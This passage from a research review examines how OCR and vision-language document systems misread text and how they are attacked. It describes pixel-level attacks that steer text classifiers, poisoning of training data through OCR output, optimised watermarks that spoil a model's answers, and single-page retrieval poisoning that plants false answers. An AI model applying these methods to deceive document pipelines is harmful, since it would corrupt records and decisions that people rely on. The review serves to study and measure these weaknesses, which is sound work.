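
Under attack, these models can also fail in much more obvious ways. Sun and colleagues saw four kinds of failure in DeepSeek-OCR: plausible substitutions, repeated paragraphs, missing text and leaked parts of the prompt. In their most extreme example, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The model repeated a sentence about children in a classroom with more and more punctuation, then output part of its prompt. On another page, the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151.

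The errors with the highest CER can be the easiest to notice. Measured against the original transcription, the longer output must have a CER of at least 253%, because correcting it requires deleting 19,636 characters, and the shorter one must have a CER of at least 72%. A program could detect both failures by checking the length of the output. A plausible substitution may leave the length unchanged and add only a fraction of a percentage point to the CER.

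### How often models silently correct text

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OCR systems correct text without marking the change. The researchers took 1,455 single-page texts from the web (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean), altered about 5% of the characters and rendered the result as clean images. They treated the altered text as correct, so changing "prbolem" to "problem" counted as an error.

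Words were altered in three ways. Scrambling changes the order of the letters inside a word, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". Visual substitution uses similar-looking letters ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaces every letter ("xkpmewqi"). The Chinese texts were not scrambled because Chinese does not put spaces between words.

The 15 systems were eight general vision-language models, five vision-language models specialised for OCR, and two conventional systems, Tesseract and docTR. The table shows results for seven of them on scrambled English text. The added WER is the difference in percentage points from the WER on the same pages without alterations.

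| System | Type | Added WER | Errors on original pages | Errors in unaltered words on scrambled pages | Errors in scrambled words | Share of misread scrambled words restored to normal spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Conventional | 0.17 | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0.69% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.13 | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0.60% | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised | 0.61 | 0.37% | 0.93% | 1.15% | 16.2% |
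| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.94 | 0.73% | 2.45% | 3.37% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.29 | 0.35% | 2.18% | 3.00% | 27.4% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised | 3.42 | 0.42% | 3.76% | 4.81% | 58.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 1.34% | 7.89% | 10.40% | 46.4% |

Lee and colleagues describe the figures in the last column as shares of all the altered words. But the four types of error they count add up to 100% for each system, with no category for correct readings, so the figures must be shares of the misread words only. Silent correction is therefore much rarer than they suggest. Qwen3.5-4B misread 3% of the scrambled words and silently corrected 27.4% of those, or about 0.8% of all scrambled words. The share is about 2.8% for olmOCR and 4.8% for InternVL, the highest of any system.

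Most of the added errors were in words that Lee and colleagues had not altered. For Qwen3.5-4B, these words account for roughly nine-tenths of the increase. The error rate on unaltered words rose about ninefold for olmOCR, but only from 0.40% to 0.57% for Tesseract. Models that restored more words also tended to make more errors elsewhere, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the two have a common cause. The correlation does not prove this, but one might expect it from models that write each word partly based on the words before it.

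For 14 of the 15 systems, random substitution caused fewer errors in English than the other two alterations did. This makes sense if the errors come from the model's knowledge of language, because "xkpmewqi" does not resemble any word the model could restore.

Lee and colleagues report that conventional systems were the least affected in all three languages, followed by OCR-specialised models and then general ones. Their figures support this only loosely. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model, did about as well in English as Tesseract, a conventional system. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate hardly changed, while Tesseract's rose slightly. In Korean, random substitution degraded Tesseract's output more than any other system's, and Tesseract's word error rate was already 40% on the original pages.

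Researchers studied when a model corrects an altered word by highlighting one word on each page and asking Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original spelling of 4.9% of scrambled words, 6.0% of words with visual substitutions, and none of the words with random substitutions. At several layers, it gave more attention weight to altered words than to the originals, so the alterations affected its internal processing.

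Lee and colleagues also compared the activations in the network's last layer for the original and scrambled versions of each word. Nineteen of the 20 restored words were in the quarter of cases where the activations differed least. The model restored roughly 19% of the about 102 words in this quarter. Lee and colleagues report 4.66%, apparently because they divided by all 409 words. Eighteen of the restored words had four to six letters and two had seven. The model restored none of the 138 longer words. Lee and colleagues call this a sharp cutoff, but 20 cases are too few to distinguish it from a gradual decline.

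Telling the model not to correct anything helped only partly. With this instruction, scrambling added 1.07 percentage points to Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate instead of 2.04, but the rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

A final test used 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes, which have no meaning to help a model guess them. Some systems transcribed each page and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which picked out the codes. These systems had a median F1 of 93.5%, compared with 68.6% for models that found the codes directly in the image. F1 combines the share of codes found with the share of answers that were right. Part of the gap may exist because Claude is better at picking out codes than the small models that worked alone, so the gap does not measure reading accuracy alone.

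The main experiment used clean, computer-generated pages and left out complete failures such as repetition loops, so its results cover less obvious errors on legible text and may not hold for poor scans. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) applies a similar test to Ancient Greek, changing the word order in some texts and the letters within words in others. The two changes test separately how much a model relies on familiar word order and on familiar spelling.

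### Invented text in historical documents

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) examined errors on 175 real scanned pages from an archive of the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Historians and human rights investigators rely on this archive. The documents are mostly typewritten, and the black-and-white microfilm scans contain heavy noise.

Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers tested only systems they could run on their own machines, 17 in total. Where a model accepted free-form instructions, they told it to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text. The table shows some of the results.

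| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DocTR | Conventional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | OCR-specialised | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

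In Gardella and colleagues' tests, vision-language models usually read a page more accurately than conventional OCR but sometimes failed badly. Their median CERs were mostly lower, but DocTR, a conventional system, had a lower mean CER than nine of the 14 vision-language results, which include Qwen 3.6 both with and without reasoning. The means therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that vision-language models consistently outperform conventional OCR.

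Gardella and colleagues identified four kinds of error. One was incomplete transcription, in which a model left out part of the page, or stopped transcribing and began to repeat itself, often where the page contained a long row of dots. These failures raise the CER.

Models also normalised spelling, though not consistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". DocTR did not appear to correct spelling, although it misread some words in other ways.

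Spurious additions are text that corresponds to nothing on the page. Where an area had no readable text, most of the models wrote plausible words instead of marking it as unreadable, and the words differed between models. In lists of names, models added names that were not on the page, even when the text was clear. In an archive like this one, such an error could falsely link a person to an investigation.

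The last kind of error is semantic substitution, in which a model replaces a word with one that changes the meaning. Models replaced one person's name with another's and one country with another, usually where the original was legible. The output stayed fluent and close to the original spelling, so the CER hardly rose.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of models changing names on legible pages, but they do not report how often each kind of error occurred.

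### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

Neither July study involved an attacker, but both suggest that an attack on a generative model would be hard to recognise from the model's output. Gardella and colleagues define a hallucination as plausible text that is unsupported by the image or contradicts it. The altered invitation fits this definition because "Jerry" is a plausible name, but the name on the page is "Terry". The image may contain traces of the perturbation, but the wrong name looks the same whether it was caused by an attacker or by the language patterns the model learned.

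Repetition loops and missing passages are not clear evidence of an attack. Sun and colleagues saw both under attack, but both also appeared in the Uruguayan transcriptions, where nobody had altered the scans to fool a model.

Counting errors would not reveal an attack that changes one word per page. The two most accurate systems on Lee and colleagues' original English pages had a word error rate of about 0.15%, so they misread roughly one word per page even without an attack.

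A wrong word that reads naturally is somewhat more suspicious in the output of a conventional recogniser, because these systems more often produce non-words, and neither Tesseract nor docTR restored any scrambled words to their normal spelling. But conventional recognisers also misread digits and split words into valid parts, so a wrong amount or a real-word error is only a reason to check the image.

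Because a generative model favours likely words, successful attacks may tend to read naturally, but neither July study tested this.

### Measures that take meaning into account

*A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) found that many studies report only CER and WER.

Several alternatives solve other problems. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) uses a character error rate that can't exceed 1 and a score for how consistently a correction program improves documents. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) separates layout errors from recognition errors. Neither would distinguish "decrease" from a harmless misspelling.

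*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* proposes semCER, the most direct attempt to account for meaning. semCER keeps the form of CER but weights each edit by its severity. For example, a reader can easily repair "strategicallv", but not an acronym that has changed from "AGFD" to "ACFD", even though each contains one wrong letter. The errors that readers had rated as most severe ranked near the top by weight.

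The paper recommends semCER for finding and grading errors and keeps CER for scoring whole transcriptions. This seems sensible, because even a heavy penalty for one word can have little effect on the average over a long document. The paper's ratings are for errors made by OCR systems, so it is unclear how well semCER would rank words that an attacker chose to look harmless.

Another approach is to measure whether other programs give the same results on the OCR output as on the correct text. *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) does this for tasks such as translation and calls the agreement a preservation score. The score captures some practical effects that CER misses, but it depends on the task. In the NATO passage, "increase" and "decrease" are both verbs, so a program that labels parts of speech could give identical labels for the original and the altered text. Even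 if the comparison includes the words themselves, 159 of the 161 word-label pairs would match, for a score of about 99%.

Gardella and colleagues propose marking a document's important information, such as names, dates and identifiers, and checking whether the OCR output gets each item right. Suppose an evaluator marked six items in the invitation: the dates of the stay, the size of the group, the venue, the date of the dinner, the length of the visit and the sender. Tesseract's output would get three of them wrong, an error rate of 50% instead of 0.82%. This proposal reflects the harm a targeted attack can do better than the others, but someone has to decide in advance what matters. A list limited to names and dates would miss the reversal in the NATO email.

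All these measures also need a correct transcription, which nobody has for a newly scanned document. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* describes an evaluation that did not need one because it scored the output for qualities such as coherence and redundancy. A repetition loop would score badly, but the altered invitation probably would not, because it is about as coherent as the original.

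## Experiments that follow an attacked image to the final answer

When another program uses the OCR output, an attacker can succeed without producing text that a person would believe. Researchers with full access to the systems they attacked have used altered images to control the decisions of simple text classifiers and to change the answers of models that answer questions about a page. Very few experiments have tested how an attacked page affects a current large language model or a search system, and none seem to have tested an agent, a program that acts on what it reads.

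### Text that nobody reads

Song and Shmatikov point out that when OCR output goes straight to a classifier, the replacement words no longer have to fit the grammar or the rest of the document. People see only the image, which looks normal, so the text can be nonsense as long as it leads the classifier to the wrong decision.

This also gives the attacker more freedom than someone who edits text directly. A person who rewrites a film review to fool a classifier has to keep it readable, because other people will see the same words. In an OCR pipeline, people see the image, while the classifier receives the text that the OCR system extracts from it.

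Causing a chosen wrong label is also easier than causing a chosen wrong transcription, because many different strings lead a classifier to the same label, while a targeted attack on a transcription fails if a single character is wrong. But the attacker needs to know more. Song and Shmatikov assume full access to both the classifier and the OCR system.

### Choosing which words to change

Song and Shmatikov split the attack into two stages. Working only with words, they first search for a text that fools the classifier. They then use their pixel-level attack to make Tesseract output that text.

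Let $h(t)$ be the classifier's score for the correct label of a text $t$. For each word $w$ in the text, the search tries every word $w'$ in a vocabulary that is within a set number of character edits, two in their experiments. It computes the change in the score,

$$\delta = h(t \text{ with } w \text{ replaced by } w') - h(t),$$

and keeps the replacement that lowers the score most. Words with no harmful replacement stay as they are. The search then sorts the chosen replacements by the size of their effect and applies them one after another, starting with the largest, until the score falls below a chosen threshold. If it runs out of replacements first, it reports failure. The limit on edits keeps each new word similar to the old one, so the image needs less change.

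An invented sentiment classifier starts from a bias of −0.4 and adds a weight for each word in a text. The weights are +1.5 for "fun", +1.2 for "best", −1.6 for "junk", −1.3 for "mess" and zero for all other words. The classifier converts the sum $s$ into a score for positive sentiment with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A review contains "best" and "fun".

| Words in the OCR output | Sum | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
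| best, fun | −0.4 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.3 | 0.91 |
| mess, fun | −0.4 − 1.3 + 1.5 = −0.2 | 0.45 |
| best, junk | −0.4 + 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.8 | 0.31 |
| mess, junk | −0.4 − 1.3 − 1.6 = −3.3 | 0.04 |

Both replacements take two character edits. Replacing "fun" with "junk" lowers the score by 0.60 and replacing "best" with "mess" lowers it by 0.46, so the search replaces "fun" first. If the attacker wants a score below 0.5, the search stops there, at 0.31. If the attacker wants a score below 0.1, the search also replaces "best" and reaches 0.04.

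With a stricter threshold, the attack can succeed despite some mistakes in the image stage. If Tesseract outputs "jun", which the classifier doesn't know, instead of "junk", the attack fails when the text still contains "best" (a score of 0.69) but works when "mess" has replaced it (a score of 0.15).

The search tests each replacement separately, so it misses interactions between them. This doesn't matter for a classifier that adds up word weights, because each word contributes the same amount regardless of the others. With a neural network, the search may change more words than necessary.

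### Sentiment and topics

Song and Shmatikov tested the full attack on three collections. Two contain film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, labelled positive or negative. The third contains posts from online newsgroups on atheism, religion, graphics and space. They classified the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and newsgroup posts using logistic regression on word counts, the same design as the invented example, and the IMDB reviews using a small convolutional network.

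| | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy on ordinary test texts | 78.4% | 90.1% | 84.7% |
| Words changed by the text search | About 30% | 1–2% | 5–34%, depending on the topics |
| Images for which Tesseract output the intended text | 92% | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| Result on 250 altered images | Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% | 86.3% of texts went to the chosen topic |

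The accuracy starts at 100% because the experiment used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. It also used only texts for which the word search had already succeeded. The percentages in the last row therefore measure how much of the attack survives the step from text to image, which is nearly all of it. They do not measure the share of all reviews whose label an attacker could change.

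On IMDB, Tesseract failed to read the attacker's intended text in about one image in nine, yet the classifier still got every one of those reviews wrong. The word search for IMDB had used strict thresholds, between 0.01 and 0.05, so a few misread words made no difference. In the newsgroup test, the share of texts classified under the attacker's chosen topic was only slightly higher than the share that Tesseract read as intended. Misread texts apparently succeeded much less often there, perhaps because the attacker needed one particular wrong topic and the search had stopped as soon as the classifier chose it.

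In one Rotten Tomatoes review, the reviewer writes that a film won't join the "best of the Swashbucklers" but is "a whole lot of fun". Tesseract transcribed these phrases as "too mess too the Swashbucklers" and "a whole lot of junk", and "one of the world's best actors" as "one too the worst best actors". Changing six of the 43 words lowered the positive score from 0.91 to 0.07. Anyone reading the output would notice at once that something had gone wrong. The search chose "too" three times, evidently because the classifier had learned to associate the word with complaints.

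The share of changed words is much higher for Rotten Tomatoes (30%) than for IMDB (1–2%), partly because Rotten Tomatoes texts are shorter. They are mostly single sentences, while IMDB reviews often run to several paragraphs. Thirty per cent of a 20-word sentence is six words, and 1.5% of a 250-word review is about four, so the number of changed words may be similar. A long review also contains many more words that the search can select.

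The classifiers differ too. Logistic regression adds up evidence from every word, so the attacker has to outweigh all the positive words that remain. A convolutional network of the kind used for IMDB typically keeps only each pattern detector's strongest response, so a few strongly negative words can dominate a long text. This would explain why so few changes pushed the score below 0.01 for IMDB, while the 30% for Rotten Tomatoes only brought it below 0.1. The two causes can't be separated in this experiment because the collection and the classifier changed together.

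Moving a post out of the religion group required changing 13% to 34% of its words, depending on the destination, compared with 5% to 14% for posts in any other group. For every pair of original and target topics, at least 97.5% of posts reached the target in the text search.

### Poisoning the training data

Organisations also train classifiers on OCR output, so an attacker can corrupt the training data. If some of the training images are adversarial, the classifier learns from misread text paired with correct labels.

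In the invented example, logistic regression adjusts the weight of each word in a training text in proportion to the difference between the label and the current score. For a positive review with the label 1 and a score of 0.91, the difference is 0.09, so the review hardly changes the weights. If OCR turns "best" and "fun" into "mess" and "junk", the score falls to 0.04 and the difference grows to 0.96. The altered review therefore raises the weights of "mess" and "junk" more than ten times as much as the original would have raised those of "best" and "fun".

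Song and Shmatikov tried this with the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They trained a classifier on clean text and used the word search to find versions of the training texts that it misclassified with high confidence. They then trained a new classifier with these versions in place of the originals, and repeated this with different shares of the training data.

Their curve plots accuracy on test reviews against the share of altered training texts, with a solid line for the classifier trained on clean text and a dashed line for the poisoned ones. The poisoned classifiers were less accurate. However, the researchers put the altered texts into the training data directly, so the curve describes what would happen if OCR output the intended text every time. They made images for only 300 of the altered texts, and Tesseract output the intended text for 91.3% of these.

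The poisoning attack is also much easier to detect than the others. It changed 87% of the words in each text on average, probably because a classifier is more confident about texts it was trained on. Anyone who opened the training file would find reviews made almost entirely of wrong words.

### Damage to text, boxes and pixels

The classifiers in these tests were simple even for 2018. Programs that extract the total from a receipt or the name from a form now usually combine the words from OCR, the position of each word on the page, and the page image. The position comes as a bounding box, a rectangle around a word or line. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025) measured how such programs respond when any of these three inputs is wrong.

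The experiments used four datasets: scanned forms (FUNSD), two sets of receipts (CORD and SROIE), and pages with questions about them (DocVQA). They covered six families of models, but most of the tests used LayoutLMv3, a transformer that processes words, their bounding boxes and pixels together.

The researchers limited how far each box could move by requiring a minimum overlap with the original box. They measured overlap as the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and kept it at or above 0.6 in the main tests. A box that slides sideways by a quarter of its width just meets this limit, because the two boxes share 0.75 of a box's area and together cover 1.25 times that area. In some tests the boxes moved at random, and in others the researchers used the gradient to find the most harmful position. For the text, they replaced 10% of the characters at random.

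The table shows how many percentage points LayoutLMv3 lost when the changes applied to whole lines. The losses are in F1 for the first three collections and, for DocVQA, in average answer similarity, which gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right.

| Altered input | FUNSD, random | FUNSD, gradient | CORD, random | CORD, gradient | SROIE, random | SROIE, gradient | DocVQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
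| Boxes | 7.9 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Boxes and pixels | 16.2 | 13.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Text | 7.3 | – | 7.1 | – | 20.8 | – | 34.5 |
| Boxes and text | 16.6 | 22.8 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.9 | 29.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 28.2 | 35.4 |

In question answering, wrong text did by far the most damage, and moving the boxes made almost no difference. With 10% of characters replaced, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error, and a model that copies its answer from the page will often copy the error. Reading forms depended more on position, because the model has to match each label with the entry beside or below it.

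Changing whole lines did more harm than changing single words. On the forms, random changes to all three inputs lowered performance by 28.9 points for lines and about 7.5 for words. Nguyen Tien and Le attribute the difference to the amount of content in a line. The limit on movement probably contributes too, since a quarter of the width of an eight-word line is the width of two words.

Gradient-based changes to the boxes did more damage than random ones in most of Nguyen Tien and Le's table. They conclude that this holds consistently, but on the forms, random changes did more damage when the pixels moved with the boxes. The gradient's advantage was clearest when boxes could barely move. With a required overlap of 0.9, gradient-based changes lowered the score on the forms by 6.5 points, compared with 0.5 for random changes.

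The researchers in this study changed the text characters directly instead of attacking OCR, so the results show how a downstream model handles damaged input, but not whether an altered image could produce that damage. Random characters also poorly represent a targeted attack, which would replace the real amount with a plausible one. When the researchers replaced the random characters with the accent-like marks that Boucher and colleagues had used against TrOCR, the loss from text alone rose from 7.3 to 16.8 points on the forms and from 7.1 to 22.4 on the CORD receipts.

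### Answers without a transcription

Some models answer questions directly from the page image without a separate OCR step, so an operator has no transcription to compare with the page. Nguyen Tien and Le say that pipelines with OCR remain dominant in business partly because an auditor can trace each value back to a box on the page.

Pintore and colleagues attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 pages from real invoices and similar documents, each with five questions. The attacker had full access to the model and knew the exact question. Knowing the question is plausible if a company asks the same one about every invoice. The researchers saved each altered page as an image file and tested it on a fresh, unmodified copy of the model.

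The target answers were short phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry". An attack on one question succeeded for nearly 100% of pages with Pix2Struct and just under 80% with Donut, even though the attack on Donut had looser limits. It could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255 and took 100 steps, compared with 8 levels and 20 steps for Pix2Struct.

They also tried confining the change to a small square in the bottom-right corner, where a stamp or logo might appear. Its sides were 15% of the page's shorter side, and each pixel in it could change by up to 96 levels. The attack still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct, even though the square usually won't cover the answer, but it worked on fewer than 20% of pages with Donut. In an OCR pipeline, a mark in an empty corner would rarely change how a line recogniser reads a total elsewhere on the page, but a model that processes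 the whole page at once can use any part of it for any answer.

Controlling several answers with one image was harder. An attack on two questions counted as a success only if both answers matched their targets exactly. The success rate fell gradually for Pix2Struct as the number of questions grew, but for Donut it was close to zero with only two questions.

The researchers also tested an untargeted attack, in which a single gradient step spoiled most answers to the question they had used. Answers to other questions about the same page mostly stayed the same, so such an attack would fail if the company asked a question the attacker had not expected.

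These untargeted results call for some caution, because both models already performed poorly on these pages before the attack. Average answer similarity was 51% for Pix2Struct and 41% for Donut, so at least 49% and 59% of their answers, respectively, did not exactly match the correct ones. A success rate that counts every wrong answer would include many that the attack did not cause. The targeted results don't have this problem, since the models would not be expected to answer "Retry" without the attack.

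Pintore and colleagues argue that the same method could make a payment agent approve the wrong amount, but they did not test amounts. Both models are also small by current standards, at 282 million and 176 million parameters.

### Spoiling every answer at once

An attacker who doesn't know the question can instead disrupt how the model represents the page. Vision-language models turn the image into a series of vectors, then generate an answer from them. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed these vectors without using any question or answer.

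They covered each page with the word "confidential" in pale diagonal type and altered only the pixels inside the letters, which made up about 8% of the page. The attack compares each vector $z_i'$ of the altered page with the corresponding vector $z_i$ of the clean page and reduces

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ \cos(z_i, z_i')\right).$$

A lower cosine means the two vectors are less alike. An average can hide a few regions that the attack has hardly affected, so the final version divides the page into groups and gives the most weight to the groups that changed least. On one of the two models, this raised the success rate from 87.6% to 96.8%.

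The researchers asked each model 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages. Three comparison conditions separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the watermark. A language model judged the answers, and the failure rate covers only questions that the tested model had answered correctly on the clean page.

| Page | Qwen2.5-VL, exact answers | Qwen2.5-VL, failures | InternVL2.5, exact answers | InternVL2.5, failures |
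|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.5% | – | 85.4% | – |
| Ordinary watermark | 82.7% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random noise | 81.8% | 5.2% | 78.0% | 8.3% |
| Optimised watermark | 2.0% | 96.8% | 18.3% | 71.9% |

The random noise had about the same strength as the optimised changes and was in the same place, so neither the watermark nor the amount of noise can explain the failures. In a smaller test with almost all of the watermark's letters in the background instead of over the text, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL still caused failures on 99% of questions. InternVL2.5, which processes the page in separate tiles, failed on 22% with the watermark in the background and 64% with it over the text.

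Fifteen volunteers judged whether they could read everything on a page. They said yes for about 98% of the attacked pages, almost the same share as for pages with an ordinary watermark. They did not copy out the text, so they may have missed an unclear digit.

Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, a model that first finds the regions of a page and then reads each region. On a scale where 0 is a perfect transcription and 1 is a complete mismatch, its text error rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 with the optimised one. To find out which stage caused the errors, they combined regions and pixels from clean and attacked versions of 200 pages. The error was only 0.07 when the model read attacked pixels using regions from the clean page, but 0.84 when it read clean pixels using regions from the attacked page. The model could still read the text, but it selected the wrong regions,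 and on 37 of the 200 pages it found none. The errors arose in the first stage partly because the researchers had aimed the attack at it.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the correct figure was 26,761. The attacker could not have chosen that number with this method. The attack also depends on knowing the model. Watermarks made for Qwen2.5-VL raised the failure rate of InternVL2.5 by only 3 percentage points over an ordinary watermark, and those made for InternVL2.5 raised Qwen2.5-VL's by 6. The increase was 38 points when watermarks made for one size of InternVL were used on another. Shrinking the pages to at most 1,280 pixels on the longer side cut the failure rate of Qwen2.5-VL from 98% to 17% in a test on 96 pages, although InternVL2.5 still failed on 49% of questions.

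### Searching page images

An attacker can also target a question-answering system that searches a collection of pages, where a single malicious page can affect answers about many others. Image-based versions of these systems turn each page into vectors without transcribing it, find the pages closest to the question and pass them to a vision-language model.

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, added one altered page to collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages. The search had to return this page for the attacker's chosen question, and the model then had to give the attacker's answer. They minimised a weighted sum of two losses. The first falls as the page becomes more similar to the chosen question and less similar to other questions. The second falls as the model becomes more likely to answer the chosen question falsely, as the attacker intends, and the other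 questions correctly. They again limited the change to each pixel to 8 brightness levels.

Attackers with full access to the models needed only one page to plant a false answer to a chosen question. Another version of the page was selected for every question and led to a useless reply, which disabled the whole system. Attackers without access to the models could still plant false answers to some chosen questions, but their attempts to disable the whole system failed.

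The main tests gave the attacker two advantages. The search usually returned only one page, so a successful attack left the model with no correct page to read. The vision-language models also had fewer than four billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently.

*Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) examines only the search step. Altered pages appeared more often among the top results of two search models, DSE and ColPali. ColPali was generally less affected, which the researchers attribute to its more complex way of matching questions with pages.

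Both studies concern systems that search images. In an archive that indexes OCR text, an altered image could instead remove a name from the index or add a false one. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run an adversarial page through OCR, indexed the resulting text, and measured which documents a search then finds.

### Large language models that receive OCR text

*AIRRI*, which aims to stop students from giving screenshots of their homework to a chatbot, reports the closest published test of a complete chain from altered page to OCR to a large language model. The researchers rendered nine university English and history assignments as images, with wider spacing, diagonal stripes and letters of uneven darkness. They ran each image through three OCR systems, pasted the raw output into ChatGPT in July 2026 and asked it to complete the assignment. Each response earned 0, 1 or 2 points,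 and the failure rate is the share of points lost.

| OCR system | CER on altered pages | WER on altered pages | Failure rate, clean | Failure rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 56% | 97% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 48% | 62% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Tesseract | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |
| All three | – | – | 7.4% | 55.6% |

Much of the overall increase in the failure rate comes from Tesseract, which extracted no usable text from the altered pages for ChatGPT to process. With Tesseract excluded, the rate rises from 8.3% to 33.3%.

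Nearly every word in EasyOCR's output was wrong, yet ChatGPT still earned 14 of the 18 possible points. Many of the words must have been close enough to the originals for ChatGPT to work out the task. GOT-OCR2 had lower error rates, but ChatGPT lost twice as many points with its output, so CER and WER did not predict the final score well. However, this comparison rests on a difference of four points across only nine assignments.

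The test provides little evidence about faint perturbations, because the stripes and uneven letters were plainly visible. The researchers did not pass the images from their pixel-level attacks to ChatGPT. An essay topic is also easy to recover from damaged text because the general idea is enough, which is not true of a bank account number.

Nguyen Tien and Le also tested language models that receive only text and box positions. The inputs that had lowered LayoutLMv3's F1 by between 28 and 29 points on FUNSD forms and SROIE receipts lowered ChatGPT 4.1 mini's by 3.4 points on the forms and 6.8 on the receipts. A small version of Llama 3 lost 7.9 points on the receipts, the most of any language model in the test. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to LayoutLMv3 because the researchers optimised the boxes for it, but the random text errors were not tailored to any model.

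Both results suggest that large language models can tolerate a good deal of damage that looks accidental. They may be much less able to correct a targeted change that replaces one valid word or amount with another. A model could notice that an altered total of 800 doesn't match the items listed on an invoice, but if the text says only "pay 800 now", the model has nothing to check the amount against.

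No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test directly how a small targeted perturbation to an image affects a large language model or an agent that receives the OCR output. Sun and colleagues mention databases, retrieval systems and agents as reasons to worry about attacks on OCR, but their experiments end at the transcription.

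## Controlled experiments on OCR errors and language processing

To measure how ordinary OCR errors affect language processing, researchers add errors to correct text at a known rate and run the same task on both versions. No attacker chooses the errors. The results show the average damage at a given error rate, and why the same rate can ruin one task but barely affect another.

### How a wrong character reaches the answer

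Language software usually works in stages. It splits text into sentences and words, breaks the words into tokens, and in many systems labels each word as a noun, a verb or part of a name. It then uses the tokens or labels to produce an answer. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so a mistake in an early stage can cause errors in later ones.

OCR errors can remove the boundaries between words and sentences. In *A Novel Pipeline for Improving Optical Character Recognition through Post-processing*, Rakshit, Mehta and Dasgupta (2023) show a printed quotation in which OCR turned "FALSE ONES. WE ARE AT THE" into "FALSEONES.WE AREATTHE". Four missing spaces reduced six words to two strings. A program that splits sentences at a full stop followed by a space would also treat the two sentences as one.

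The next stage breaks words into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "system" is usually a single token, and the model has learned its use from many examples. The misspelling "syftcm" is not in the vocabulary, so this stage splits it into fragments, perhaps "sy", "ft" and "cm". These fragments occur in many unrelated words and carry little information about systems. The model must therefore rely on the surrounding words, which may also contain errors.

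When OCR misreads a word, a program that labels parts of speech can mislabel both that word and the words near it. In a handwritten sample that Rakshit and colleagues tested, TrOCR read "did not even notice it" as "did not seven notice it". The program will probably label "seven" as a number, and it may then label "notice" as a noun, because nouns often follow numbers. *OCR Quality and NLP Preprocessing* (2019) tested part-of-speech labelling on English and German text, mostly with artificial errors, and found that even a small drop in OCR quality raised the error rate considerably.

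Some errors pass through all these stages undetected. In the same sample, TrOCR also read "optical character recognition" as "political character recognition". The number of words is unchanged, "political" is a common word, and both words are adjectives. The error becomes apparent only at the end, when a search for "optical" fails to find the line.

OCR errors can also have no effect on later processing. A lost comma may cause mistakes in a program that analyses grammar, but it makes no difference to one that counts words to identify the topic.

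### How much text survives

Suppose a recogniser gets each character wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. A five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are, which has a probability of

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90.$$

For a sentence of 100 characters, the probability is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

A character error rate (CER) of 2% is at the limit of what the review of Australian newspaper digitisation rated as good. But at that rate, about one in ten words and nearly seven in eight sentences contain an error.

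Real errors are not independent. A stain, a fold or a patch of faint ink damages neighbouring characters together, and a generative model that writes one wrong token is more likely to get the next one wrong. Suppose nine-tenths of the lines have a CER of 0.2% and the remaining tenth has a CER of 18.2%. The average is still 2%, but the share of 100-character sentences without an error becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.998^{100} + 0.1 \times 0.818^{100} \approx 0.74.$$

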